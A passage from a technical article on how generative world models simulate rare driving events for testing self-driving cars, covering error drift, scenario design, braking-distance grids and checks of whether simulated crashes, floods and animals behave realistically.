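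On 100 recorded clips, HelloWorld's generated distances were wrong by 2.3 metres on average. Compressing and restoring real scans introduced an error of only about 0.4 metres. Most of the error therefore seems to come from inferring distance from images, though the two tests used different versions of the compressor. The average doesn't show how much of the error comes from distant buildings and how much from the car ahead.

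The model would probably simulate an elephant less accurately than these recorded streets, and nobody can calculate how much less without a real scan for comparison. The team also warns that its compression can lose thin structures and rare returns, so a simulated elephant could be missing its tail and part of its trunk.

Droplets, dust and smoke cause similar trouble because they scatter laser pulses. HelloWorld has produced lidar data for a street in light fog, but its developers say the example is not a measured physical simulation of fog. Waymo's tornado and fire scenes contain debris and smoke much denser than light fog.

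*Sensor2Sensor* (2026), a paper that came partly out of an internship at Waymo, starts from real footage of strange scenes. Its model converts dashcam video into images from several cameras plus lidar returns, as the Waymo World Model also does. Training such a model requires dashcam video paired with a robotaxi's sensor data. The researchers had no such pairs, so they made them from real driving logs. They reconstructed each log with a form of Gaussian splatting that includes motion, then rendered it as a dashcam would have filmed it. They then trained a diffusion model to turn the rendered video back into a full log.

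This model could take a tourist's video of an elephant as input, so the animal's appearance and movement would come from real footage. The model would still have to infer the lidar data, because the training pairs contain only what the fleet recorded.

Waymo's interactive viewer shows simulated lidar returns from an elephant. Visitors can rotate the points and recognize the animal, but they can't tell whether a real elephant would have produced the same returns. Neither of the two systems described in detail shows an unusual animal in lidar. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* shows tigers and horses only in camera video, and the lidar examples in *HelloWorld* show ordinary streets.

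### Long scenes and the efficient variant

Errors build up in long simulated scenes because the earlier frames come from the model and contain small faults. In basic training, the earlier frames come from real video, which does not have these faults. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* calls this mismatch exposure bias, the standard term.

If each new frame shifts the elephant's apparent distance by one centimetre, ten seconds at 24 frames per second gives 240 shifts. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel, typically leaving an error of about 15 centimetres, but shifts in the same direction add up to 2.4 metres. A learned model can easily produce shifts in the same direction, because any consistent bias repeats with every frame.

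*HelloWorld* gives some idea of the size of the problem. In its single-camera driving tests, the camera's path in the generated video strayed from the commanded path by about 0.7 metres in clips of roughly three seconds, and by 5.6 metres in clips of about ten seconds. Some of that growth is expected because a car travels further in ten seconds.

Both teams counter the drift by training their models on imperfect history. The HelloWorld team adds noise and distortion to the earlier frames. It also has the model generate some of the history itself, then trains it to continue from there towards the real recording. In the last stage of training, Xiaomi replaces real history with the model's own frames.

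Xiaomi's system also reconstructs the street in 3D as the car moves. It renders this reconstruction from the car's next position and uses the result, gaps included, as a rough guide for generating the new frame. This should keep buildings and lane markings in place, though *Xiaomi Auto World Model* supports the claim with example images, not measurements.

Long scenes also take a lot of computation, because every denoising step runs the network again. Developers reduce the computation by distillation, which trains a second network to reach the original's result in fewer, larger steps. Xiaomi cut the number of steps from 50 to 4. Its model can generate scenes of up to a minute, taking 0.19 seconds per frame for one camera and 0.46 seconds for three. At ten frames per second, a one-minute scene with three cameras would take about four and a half minutes to generate.

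HelloWorld went from 20 steps to 4, and the time to generate six seconds of video from seven cameras on eight processors fell from 358 seconds to 78, excluding the time to write files. On clips that began with a real frame, the fast version was also more accurate in camera direction, with an error of 1.7 degrees compared with 2.0 for the original. An intermediate version without the final stage of training, in which the fast network works from its own earlier output, had an error of 2.6 degrees, so that stage probably explains much of the gain.

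Waymo's more efficient variant has the same purpose. Waymo says it keeps "high realism and fidelity" and describes it as real-time in one caption, which would make it far faster than HelloWorld. Waymo doesn't say whether it used distillation, how long the scenes can run or what hardware they need. The variant's long clips, which play at four times normal speed, show a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane, a busy neighbourhood, motorcyclists on a steep street and an SUV making a U-turn. The strangest event that Waymo attributes to this variant in the post is the wrong-way driver.

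The choice of clips may mean nothing, but distillation can narrow the range of what a model generates. Some methods penalise the fast network heavily for unrealistic scenes but hardly at all for leaving out unusual ones. Rare events could then disappear while ordinary traffic looked as good as before. HelloWorld's comparison of its slow and fast versions doesn't test for this. Waymo would have to check whether the variant efficient enough to run at scale still generates rare events, such as encounters with elephants, as well as the full model does.

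## Choosing a rare event and specifying it

Before the Waymo World Model can generate an elephant, an engineer has to decide that elephants are worth testing, then specify where the animal stands, how fast the car is going and how slippery the road is. Waymo's February post shows the results of such choices but doesn't explain how the company makes them. An older paper, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail, describing how Waymo assembled tests in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve.

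### Where the events come from

Past crashes and near misses are the obvious place to start. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company drew its early collision tests from crash databases and from studies that record people's everyday driving. Kusano and colleagues explain that it needed both because crash databases rely on police reports and later investigations, so they contain little information about how the vehicles moved before the impact, and they undercount some kinds of crash. Recordings from instrumented cars and dashcams supply some of this missing information and include near misses.

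Public incident reports can give just as little detail. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic "at a high rate of speed" and hit a Waymo car that had begun to slow. The report gives no speeds, distances or road surface, and the public version omits the exact date and street names. Waymo can presumably reconstruct the crash from the car's log, but an outside researcher would have to assume most of the numbers.

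A reported outcome may also have more than one possible cause. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, points out that a robotaxi may enter a closed construction zone because it missed the signs, or because it recognised one danger but prioritised avoiding another. An engineer would test for the first cause with hard-to-see signs, and for the second with clear signs and a competing hazard.

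Past incidents also give engineers reason to choose ordinary events. Streetsblog SF's *San Diego is latest California city to welcome Waymo* (2025) mentions that a Waymo car killed a cat, which led to calls for changes in how the cars behave around small animals. This suggests that engineers should simulate cats well before elephants. Cats are also much harder for a lidar to detect than the large animals in Waymo's February clips.

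Engineers can find other tests by comparing a new city with the old one. When Waymo expanded from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers began with the Chandler tests. They could leave out roundabouts, which the new areas didn't have, but had to consider light-rail crossings. They then measured what was more common on the new streets and found eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The engineers added tests in which someone breaks out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

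Conflicts were too rare to count, so the engineers looked for conditions that might lead to them, such as dense crowds. This works for conditions that are common in a city, but the engineers would not have found snow in New Orleans this way. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists that city's once-in-a-century snowfall among the events Waymo prepares for in simulation. Denver, which Quartz (2026) describes as central to Waymo's push into colder climates, is an easier case because engineers can record snow there every winter. They could treat wildlife in the same way, with elk in Denver and alligators in Tampa, but the weather post doesn't mention animals.

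Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes a method for analysing self-driving software in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, then the conditions that could cause them in the worst surroundings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) pairs each scene with something the car might do in it. This turns "elephant on the road" into several tests, because the car might brake too late, swerve into oncoming traffic, or mistake a shadow for an elephant and brake hard in front of a truck.

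This approach can produce tests for events that have never happened, but only if the analysts have a category for them. Waymo's 2022 method systematically combined types of road user with positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, and discarded combinations that couldn't lead to a conflict. The paper's examples of road users are cars, heavy vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so combining those types would not produce a test involving an elephant.

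### Letting software search for trouble

Software can also search for dangerous scenes by changing ordinary ones. Waymo says closed-loop simulation lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them, but it doesn't describe how it searches. *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which uses a large language model to guide the search.

The researchers first trained a network on recorded traffic from German highways and from streets in Boston and Singapore. The network compresses a traffic scene into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder turns such a list back into a path for every vehicle. The language model then reads a description of a scene, picks out an interaction that could become dangerous, and sets the weights $w_i$ in the following sum:

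$$L_{\text{total}}(z) = \sum_i w_i\, L_i\big(\text{Decoder}(z, C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the map and other context, and each $L_i$ is a penalty calculated from the vehicles' paths. One penalty shrinks as the sideways gap between two vehicles closes, so a large weight on it pushes them together. Others keep the motion smooth. The program adjusts $z$ to minimise the total. In one car park example, the language model raised a vehicle's speed by 2 metres per second, which made it cut in on the tested car.

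Wang and colleagues count a scene as "long-tail" if it meets three danger thresholds, including a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. With the language model, the share of such scenes rose from 17.0% to 22.8%, but random changes to the vehicles' motion, without the language model, produced 21.6%. The team ran 120 trials in the CARLA simulator, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points is only one or two scenes. The language model's scenes also scored slightly higher for realistic motion, at 52.3% against 50.0%.

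A bigger problem is that collisions occurred in 97.1% of the most challenging scenes and in 96.2% of the "relatively safe" ones. If nearly every run ends in a crash, the test can't separate good driving software from bad. The search also changed only vehicle paths, so it could find a more dangerous cut-in but couldn't put an elephant on the road. The researchers leave weather and road conditions to future work.

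### What each control fixes

Once engineers have chosen an event, they have to describe it in a form a computer can run. Kusano and colleagues use three standard levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the event in words, such as "an elephant steps onto the road". A logical scenario gives ranges for the parameters, such as an elephant 15 to 100 metres ahead. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value, and is the only one of the three that somebody else can repeat as a test.

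Driving action control, one of three controls Waymo gives its engineers, makes the simulated view follow specific driving inputs. In a closed-loop test, the Waymo Driver supplies those inputs, so the engineer sets only the car's starting state. Engineers can also use this control to run counterfactuals, which are simulated versions of a real drive with something changed. In Waymo's example, the Driver yielded during a real drive, and engineers want to know whether it could safely have driven more confidently.

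A counterfactual can keep the original route or take a completely new one. On a completely new route, a reconstruction would break down because it lacks recorded views. The World Model fills in the missing views with plausible scenery that may not match the real place. For example, a simulated side street may have a driveway where the real one has a wall.

Scene layout control sets the roads, the traffic signals, and the position and behaviour of other road users. It comes closest to a concrete scenario and leaves mainly appearance to the model. But the more of a driver's behaviour the engineer scripts, the less that driver can react to the tested car.

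Language control sets the weather and time of day, or generates a whole scene from text. Waymo shows six times of day and five kinds of weather, which would give 30 versions of one street if every time can be combined with every kind of weather. In a December 2025 demonstration, Waymo had similarly used text for weather and time of day, and structured inputs for road users and traffic lights.

Waymo calls language its most flexible control, but it is probably the least exact. An engineer can ask for an elephant 45 metres away, but Waymo hasn't shown that the model will put it at 45 metres rather than 35. Layout control could set the distance if it supports elephants, but Waymo doesn't say whether it does.

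Engineers can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Waymo says this gives the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulation is based on real footage. The model still has to generate whatever was outside the frame, as well as the lidar data. If the Driver brakes where the person filming didn't, the model must also generate everything that happens from then on.

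A fully invented scene gives engineers the most freedom, since they can put any hazard on any street, but details such as an elephant's walk or the traffic's response to it are not based on a real event. A converted video is based on a real event, but it limits engineers to what somebody happened to film, at the speed and distance at which they filmed it.

A real drive with one thing changed is usually the better test. The street and traffic come from a log, and the engineer can run the drive with and without the elephant to see what difference the animal makes. Both versions should use generated sensor data, because otherwise the Driver might be responding to flaws in the generated images rather than to the elephant. Waymo was making such changes by 2022. Its staff recorded safe encounters on a test track, then altered the other vehicles' positions or speeds in the data to make the encounters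 urgent. Kusano and colleagues say Waymo used fully synthetic scenes for events that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail.

### Writing scenes by the thousand

Hand-written scenes are limited to what their writers think of. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes a way to produce scenes in bulk. The team started from 10,000 real driving clips and their descriptions. For each new scene, they separately picked the road, traffic, weather and light, visibility, hazardous object, course of events, and the car's response at random, then combined these choices into a prompt for a video generator.

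The generator could use the text alone, the text plus the first frame of a real clip, or the text plus one second of real video, which also preserves how the traffic was moving. These three modes cover much the same range as Waymo's options, from a fully invented scene to a real drive with a new hazard.

Making these choices separately produces strange combinations, as intended, but some are impossible. The team therefore checked each prompt for physical consistency before generating the videos, including whether the light suited the weather, whether a hidden object had something to hide behind, and whether the car had enough time to react and enough road to stop. It fixed the prompts that failed. Because a consistent prompt can still produce a bad video, it also reviewed the finished videos by hand and discarded the bad ones. The paper lists about 29,000 generated clips in a training set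 of 12.6 million.

Xiaomi made these clips to train its world model, so a training clip can specify that the car brakes in time. To use the procedure for testing, engineers would have to leave the car's response open, because that is what they want to find out. The check on stopping distance would still be useful for showing in advance which scenes give a car enough room to stop.

### One elephant, 240 runs

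That check needs only school physics. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Waymo. An elephant steps out ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second. The car takes half a second to respond, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and braking $a$, it needs

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8.9 + 26.6 \approx 36 \text{ metres.}$$

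On snow, where it might manage only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 89 metres.

The car could also steer. Suppose that moving 3 metres sideways clears the animal, the next lane is empty, and the tyres grip equally well in both directions. The car then needs

$$d_{\text{steer}} = v\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3}{a}}\right)$$

which is about 27 metres on a normal road and 40 on snow. This flatters steering, because it ignores the room the car needs to straighten up. An elephant is also about twice as long as that sideways move, so the manoeuvre works only if part of the animal is still off the road.

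Waymo says its software distinguishes normal road, slush, snow and ice, so these are a natural choice of surfaces. The table gives the distances in metres needed to stop and to steer clear at four speeds.

| Speed | Normal (6 m/s²) | Slush (3 m/s²) | Snow (2 m/s²) | Ice (1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 11 / 13 | 18 / 17 | 24 / 20 | 44 / 26 |
| 30 mph | 22 / 20 | 37 / 26 | 52 / 30 | 97 / 40 |
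| 40 mph | 36 / 27 | 62 / 34 | 89 / 40 | 169 / 53 |
| 50 mph | 53 / 34 | 94 / 43 | 136 / 50 | 261 / 66 |

The elephant can also appear 15, 25, 45, 70 or 100 metres ahead, by day, at dusk or at night. Five distances, four speeds, four surfaces and three kinds of light make 240 runs. In 105 of them the car can stop in time, so they test braking. In another 45 it can't stop in time but can steer clear, for example at 40 mph on snow with the elephant 45 metres away. Most of these 45 runs combine high speed with poor grip, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to steer clear grows only in proportion to it.

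In the remaining 90 runs, no driver with a half-second delay could avoid the elephant by either method, and few people react faster than that when surprised. Some of these runs are still worth keeping because braking reduces the harm. For example, a car travelling at 40 mph on a normal road when the elephant is 25 metres away would slow to about 25 mph before hitting it.

Neither formula includes light, so both give the same answer by day and by night. Darkness would matter if it made the car take longer to recognise the elephant. At 40 mph on a normal road, with the elephant 45 metres away, a half-second delay leaves 9 metres to spare, and a one-second delay leaves half a metre.

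Many of the 240 runs are therefore not very informative. If the delay doubles from half a second to a second, only 18 change from avoidable to unavoidable. Kusano and colleagues saw no need to include many runs that were too easy or impossible for their benchmark, a simulated attentive driver. They varied that driver's response time to check that quick and slow responses produced different test results, and added more tests where they didn't. For the elephant, that would mean placing more runs near the distances in the table.

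The grid also leaves out the elephant's direction, oncoming traffic and a car close behind. Adding three options for each would increase the number of runs from 240 to 6,480, a problem engineers call parameter explosion. Waymo handled this in 2022 by choosing representative cases and ignoring details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a road has three lanes or five when a car pulls out into the nearest one. Waymo's elephant clip shows one combination from a grid like this, but viewers can't tell which one because the company doesn't give the car's speed or its distance from the elephant.

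## Checking that a generated event behaves like a real one

Suppose the Driver meets one of those generated elephants at 40 mph and stops with 9 metres to spare. The result is useful only if the car would also have stopped for a real elephant on the same road. Engineers call the difference between how a car performs in simulation and how it would perform in the same event on the road the sim-to-real gap. For an event $e$ and a measure of success $m$, such as avoiding a collision, it is

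$$\Delta(e) = \mathbb{E}[m \mid e,\ \text{simulation}] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid e,\ \text{road}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. If the Driver avoids 95 of 100 simulated deer but would avoid only 85 of 100 real ones, the gap is ten percentage points, and the simulator makes the car look safer than it is. The gap can also be negative, in which case engineers may spend months fixing faults that the car doesn't have.

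*Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a March 2026 survey by Zeng and Dong, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to errors in rendering and motion, sensor noise and calibration, the behaviour of other road users, and biases in the training data. It also warns that a generated scene can look sharp and still be useless for judging a driving decision, for instance if it misrepresents how other drivers interact with the car.

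### What a realism score measures

The usual scores for appearance are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). To calculate FID, a program passes many real and generated frames through a network trained to recognise objects. The network turns each frame into 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. For each of the two collections, the program then computes the average of these numbers, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together. The score is

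$$D = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left[\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. If the network produced only one number per frame, this would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower score is better. FVD uses the same formula with a network that recognises actions in video, so it describes whole clips and responds to motion. FID would catch smeared lane markings or snow with the wrong texture, and FVD would also catch flicker.

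FID and FVD compare the generated clips with the real ones as collections, without matching each generated clip to the event it should reproduce. Suppose 50 of 100 real clips end in a crash. A model could reverse every outcome and still generate 50 crashes, and its FVD could be excellent. FID also ignores the order of the frames, so reversing a clip of a walking elephant doesn't change the score.

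*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) notes that FVD and similar measures are not designed to detect violations of physical laws. It is also unclear what footage a never-seen event should be compared with. Even a perfect clip of an elephant would score badly against ordinary driving footage, because that footage doesn't contain elephants.

### Whether camera and lidar agree

A simple check is to project a generated elephant's lidar points into the camera image, where software has outlined the elephant, and count how many fall inside the outline. This would catch an elephant that appears half a metre further left in the lidar data than in the camera image. The Waymo Driver might treat such a mismatch as a sensor fault and respond in a way it never would on the road.

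The projection misses errors in distance, because a point that moves further away along the camera's line of sight lands on the same pixel. The animal's feet can reveal these errors. On a flat road, a camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, sees a point on the ground at distance $z$

$$\frac{f\,h}{z}$$

pixels below the horizon. With a camera 2 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet appear 67 pixels below the horizon at 30 metres and 57 pixels below it at 35. If the image puts the elephant at 30 metres and the lidar puts it at 35, the ten-pixel discrepancy should be easy to detect.

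Flooded streets need a different test because still water often reflects laser pulses away from the car, which may leave holes in a real lidar scan. A model that has learned that roads reflect pulses back to the sensor might fill those holes with a dry road surface, while the camera images show a flood.

Some systems are designed so that their camera and lidar data are likely to agree. Zeng and Dong describe two, BEVWorld and OmniGen, that generate both from one shared overhead map of the scene. HelloWorld gets a similar effect by generating its lidar data from the finished images. In either case, the camera and lidar data can be wrong in the same way, so checking that they agree can rule out some bad scenes but can't show that a generated elephant has the right shape.

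### Water, grip and flying debris

Physics errors in a generated event can change which driving decision is right. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (January 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated clips with filmed experiments. The paper tested models that are now old, including early versions of Sora and Runway, and reported that their physical understanding was "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism."

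Newer models still make many errors. Lin and colleagues had 459 people rate 2,000 clips from eight models from 1 to 5. Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1 tied for the highest overall score, 3.28. The larger of two models from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, on which HelloWorld and OmniDreams are built, scored 2.91. The models averaged lowest, 2.79, on the motion and collisions of solid objects, which matter in most driving tests. They averaged 3.08 on fluids, where a typical fault is water that flows convincingly but disappears. The study did not include Genie 3, and most of its prompts concern everyday events, so its scores can't be used to estimate an error rate for Waymo's simulator.

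*FluidGen* (2026), an October paper on generating smoke, fire and similar scenes, is closer to Waymo's tornado and fire clips. It gives examples of visible faults, such as a plume that rises too uniformly and a debris cloud that doesn't swirl properly. The paper attributes such faults to training on ordinary video, where errors in appearance dominate and subtle errors in motion easily go uncorrected. To address this, it has the model predict the fluid's velocity at each point along with the picture. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), earlier methods that combined video generation with physical rules or simulators reduced violations of physics but did not eliminate them.

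For a flood, engineers can measure where the waterline crosses objects of known size. A wheel 70 centimetres across with its lower half under water implies a depth of 35 centimetres, and a hydrant on the same level street should imply the same depth. Comparing the two would catch a flood that is ankle-deep at the kerb and door-high on a parked car. A model that generates only sensor data can produce such contradictions because it doesn't store a water depth. The floating furniture in Waymo's flood clip is a poor guide to depth, because a 50-kilogram sofa with a base of 1.8 square metres floats once the water is about 3 centimetres up its base, at least until it soaks some up.

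Tyre grip is easier to check. Engineers can estimate the virtual car's path from the generated video and calculate how quickly it slowed down. If a car on snow stops in the same distance as it would on a dry road, the model has reproduced the look of snow but not the loss of grip.

Debris can be checked in a similar way, by tracking an object and comparing its acceleration with the force of the wind. Ignoring friction with the ground, an object at rest reaches half the wind speed after

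$$t = \frac{2m}{\rho\,C A w}$$

where $m$ is its mass, $\rho$ the density of air, $C$ a drag coefficient, $A$ the area facing the wind and $w$ the wind speed. A 10-kilogram tumbleweed 2 metres across, in a wind of 15 metres per second and with a drag coefficient of 0.5, should take about 0.7 seconds. A one-tonne object of the same size and shape would take over a minute. This would catch a tumbleweed that pulls away as slowly as a car, which matters because the Driver has to predict where it will be when they meet.

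### How other road users and animals respond

For ordinary traffic, engineers can rerun many recorded situations in the simulator and check whether the distributions of measurements, such as how long drivers take to brake and how much space they leave, match those in the recordings. They need the whole distribution because the average can be right even when the dangerous cases are missing. If every simulated driver brakes after exactly one second, the average may match real traffic, but the simulator will never produce a distracted driver who takes three seconds.

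For animals, the measures might be walking speed and how often the animal stops in the lane when a car approaches. Wildlife and livestock videos could supply real values, though they overrepresent dramatic behaviour. The check would detect the error if a simulated elephant always stepped aside. It would be less reliable for judging how an elephant responds to a quiet electric car braking hard in front of it, because few people have filmed that.

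The same problem arises with crashes. A simulator can show plausible drivers in plausible traffic and still get the outcome wrong when two vehicles are about to collide.

### Crashes that fail to happen

Because driving logs contain few crashes, a model trained on them learns what follows danger only from the cases that ended well. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias and tested for it in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 10, 2026).

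The researchers selected 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the filming car. They gave each model one frame from before the impact and the filming car's path, but nothing about how other road users would move. The model then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video. The researchers repeated this test with starting frames from about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Human labellers viewed the clips in random order and marked each as a collision or not, without knowing which model had generated it.

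At a closing speed of 30 mph, vehicles half a second from impact are less than 7 metres apart, so the outcome should rarely be in doubt. The table shows results from that starting point and for 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection.

| Model | Accident footage in its driving data | Collisions generated in 100 accident scenes | False collisions in 50 safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | No accident dataset | 9% | 2% |
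| GEM | About 20 of 3,211 hours | 12% | 2% |
| Neutral world model | 41% of training samples | 86% | 8% |

The neutral world model is the researchers' own. It generated false collisions in four of 50 clips (8%), which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 19%. On 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes, no model generated false collisions more than 1% of the time.

Vista and GEM did well in evaluations that did not check whether the right crashes happened. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported beating the best earlier driving world model by 55% on FID and 27% on FVD. Hassan, Stapf and colleagues (2024), in *GEM*, improved on Vista's FVD, but not on its FID for nuScenes. Because FVD has limits, they also asked people to compare the two models' 15-second clips, and GEM won the vote for more realistic dynamics by 75 to 23.

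Gao and colleagues and Hassan and colleagues also both started from a general video model, Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a still image into a short video, and trained it further on driving. Broad pre-training therefore did not by itself prevent the error. The neutral world model started from Stable Video Diffusion too, so its advantage came from the later training.

That training differed in two main ways. Besides adding accident videos, the researchers increased the penalty for errors in the parts of the picture occupied by other road users. The usual squared error is multiplied by a weight

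$$W = 1 + q\,\bar{A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is larger in those areas and $q$ is 1 when their positions are available and 0 otherwise. Without such a weight, the background dominates the training, since a pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image. The researchers tested the effect of the weight on scenes with scripted motion, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 86% comes from the weight and how much from the accident videos.

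Two features of the test probably favoured the neutral world model. It had trained on other videos from the same dashcam collection, whereas Vista and GEM had not. The path given to each model also covered the seconds after the impact, so a sudden stop could hint at a crash. All three models received this path, but only the neutral world model had trained on thousands of crashes, which might have taught it to link sudden stops with collisions. These advantages could account for part of the difference, but they don't explain why Vista and GEM missed around nine in ten collisions that were half a second away.

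Most often, the crash was missing because the filming car left the path the researchers had set, for example by slowing down before the conflict. In other clips, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing because they moved at similar speeds or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the accident scenes for both Vista and GEM. In other scenes, the other road user swerved, changed speed or vanished. In one real side collision, a van crossed in front of the filming car. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM stopped the filming car.

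A Driver that brakes too late could pass a test in a simulator with this fault. Some of the patterns are easy to detect automatically. Comparing the car's path in the generated video with the path the software commanded would show whether the car slowed down without a command, and tracking each vehicle would show whether one vanished. A lead car that speeds up in time to avoid a collision is harder to detect, because real drivers sometimes do that.

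Scripting the other road user's path is another way to get a simulator to generate the crash. The researchers tested this in 158 nuScenes scenes by giving their model an invented path for a vehicle or pedestrian. Vehicles made about 96% of the scripted sideways shift and pedestrians about 84%. The control is good, but a pedestrian who covers only 84% of the distance may stop just short of the car.

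### The pedestrian dummy

The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions. They drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart while somebody pulled the cart across the road. They made six runs at about 2 to 4 metres per second (4 to 9 mph), two with snow on the site. In half the runs, the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle.

They took ten images from each run, five from before the dummy began to cross and five from while the van was responding. For each image, a world model generated one future in which the van continued and one in which it braked. A formula then scored the two futures on safety, progress and comfort to select one. The selection counted as correct if it matched what the human driver had done.

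Before the dummy started crossing, all of Vista's decisions were correct, as were 90% of the neutral world model's. The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake one image too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model's decision was to brake every time, while Vista's was to brake only 30% of the time. In one of Vista's generated futures, the dummy stayed at about the same distance even though the van was supposed to be driving towards it.

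The 60 images come from only six slow runs, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. The neutral world model never drove the van, and it couldn't have done so in real time because it took about 23 seconds to generate each clip. It also uses only one front camera and produces no lidar. A larger test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. Each scene had two proposed paths, exactly one of which was good. Choosing with Vista gave a driving score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral world model gave 0.783. The best possible score was 0.959, and choosing at random would have given roughly 0.5.

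The researchers did not test Waymo's model. Genie 3 is newer than Stable Video Diffusion and may have learned from far more crash footage. But Waymo then trained its simulator further for driving, possibly mainly on its own logs, nearly all of which end safely. One of Waymo's February clips shows the vehicle ahead driving into tree branches, so the model can generate at least some impacts. However, a clip made to show an impact doesn't show how often the model would generate one unprompted when the Driver brakes too late. Waymo could find out by running the Wisconsin test on its own simulator.

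### When there is no recording to compare with

The Wisconsin researchers knew that each of their 100 scenes had ended in a crash. A never-seen event has no known outcome to compare against, and there is no data for the road term in the formula for the sim-to-real gap. Zeng and Dong found that standard protocols for measuring synthetic data's long-tail coverage, realism and effect on closed-loop safety were "still missing." Engineers can still collect partial evidence of whether a generated event behaves like a real one.

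They can start by matching generated events with events that somebody did record. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, show how to do this carefully. The benchmark contains 66 physical experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model continues the video for five seconds, and a program measures how far the movement in its clip overlaps with the movement in the real one. Two real takes never match perfectly either, so the overlap between them, $r$, sets the ceiling for the generated clip's overlap, $v$:

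$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{v}{r}\right)$$

If two real takes overlap by 0.60 and the generated clip overlaps with the real one by 0.45, the clip scores 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The full score averages three such overlap scores and a comparison of pixel errors. Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the original benchmark, including vague prompts and stray movements in the real videos. The ranking of six models changed noticeably after they corrected these faults and changed the scoring, so a comparison with real footage can mislead if the prompts, videos or scoring are flawed.

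Waymo could use this approach for braking on wet roads or for deer, but good results on deer wouldn't prove much about elephants if the simulator had been trained on the fleet's recordings of deer. A harder test would be to remove every horse from the driving logs before training, generate horses, and compare them with the withheld recordings. Genie 3 would still have been trained on ordinary video of horses but not on lidar scans of them, which is presumably also true of elephants. Repeating this with cows and deer would give a range of errors for animals missing from the driving logs. Waymo would still have to assume that the error for elephants falls within that range, even though elephants are much larger and move differently.

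Engineers could collect real sensor data by staging some rare events on a closed course, though they could not stage a tornado. They could flood a test road to a measured depth, or pull a full-size model elephant across it, then generate the same scene and compare the two sets of data. The flooded road would be a close substitute for a real flood. The model elephant would test size and distance, but its surface may reflect laser light differently from hide, and it would not react to the car.

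Converted dashcam footage has the opposite strengths: the animal's movement is real, but its lidar returns and any reaction to the Driver are generated.

Engineers can also compare the car's responses instead of the pixels. They run the same software on a real recording and on a generated copy, then compare when it detects the hazard, when it brakes and how close it gets to the hazard. An error in a generated elephant, such as a wrong shade of grey or a small flaw in the legs, matters only if it changes the Driver's behavior, for example by delaying braking by half a second. The comparison has to include closed-loop runs. Zeng and Dong cite work in which driving models with similar errors on recorded routes succeeded in anywhere from 20% to 100% of closed-loop tests.

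They also propose a number for the mismatch, the Closed-loop Safety Gap:

$$\text{CSG} = F - \left(1 - \frac{\text{collision rate}}{\text{route complexity}}\right)$$

where $F$ is a score for visual or predictive accuracy between 0 and 1. A large positive value means that the scenes look right but the car drives badly. This could mislead if engineers count the collisions inside the world model itself. With $F$ at 0.9, a route complexity of 1 and a true collision rate of 30%, the gap is 0.2. A simulator that erases nine in ten of those collisions would show a rate of 3% and a gap of −0.07, so the worse simulator would get the better result.

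Comparing responses therefore works best when the real run includes the difficult outcome. If the Driver responded to simulated horses and floods as it did to real horses and staged floods, the elephant test would be more credible, but only for the version tested. A version that brakes for any large object would respond correctly even to a crudely simulated elephant. A later version might use finer details, such as how the animal's legs move, to predict where it will go, and Waymo would then have to check whether the simulator gets those details right.

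## Running the Driver through the event and scoring it

In a closed-loop test, the simulator and the Driver take turns. The Driver uses the generated sensor data to choose a path, a vehicle model moves the virtual car, the other road users respond, and the simulator generates the view from the new position.

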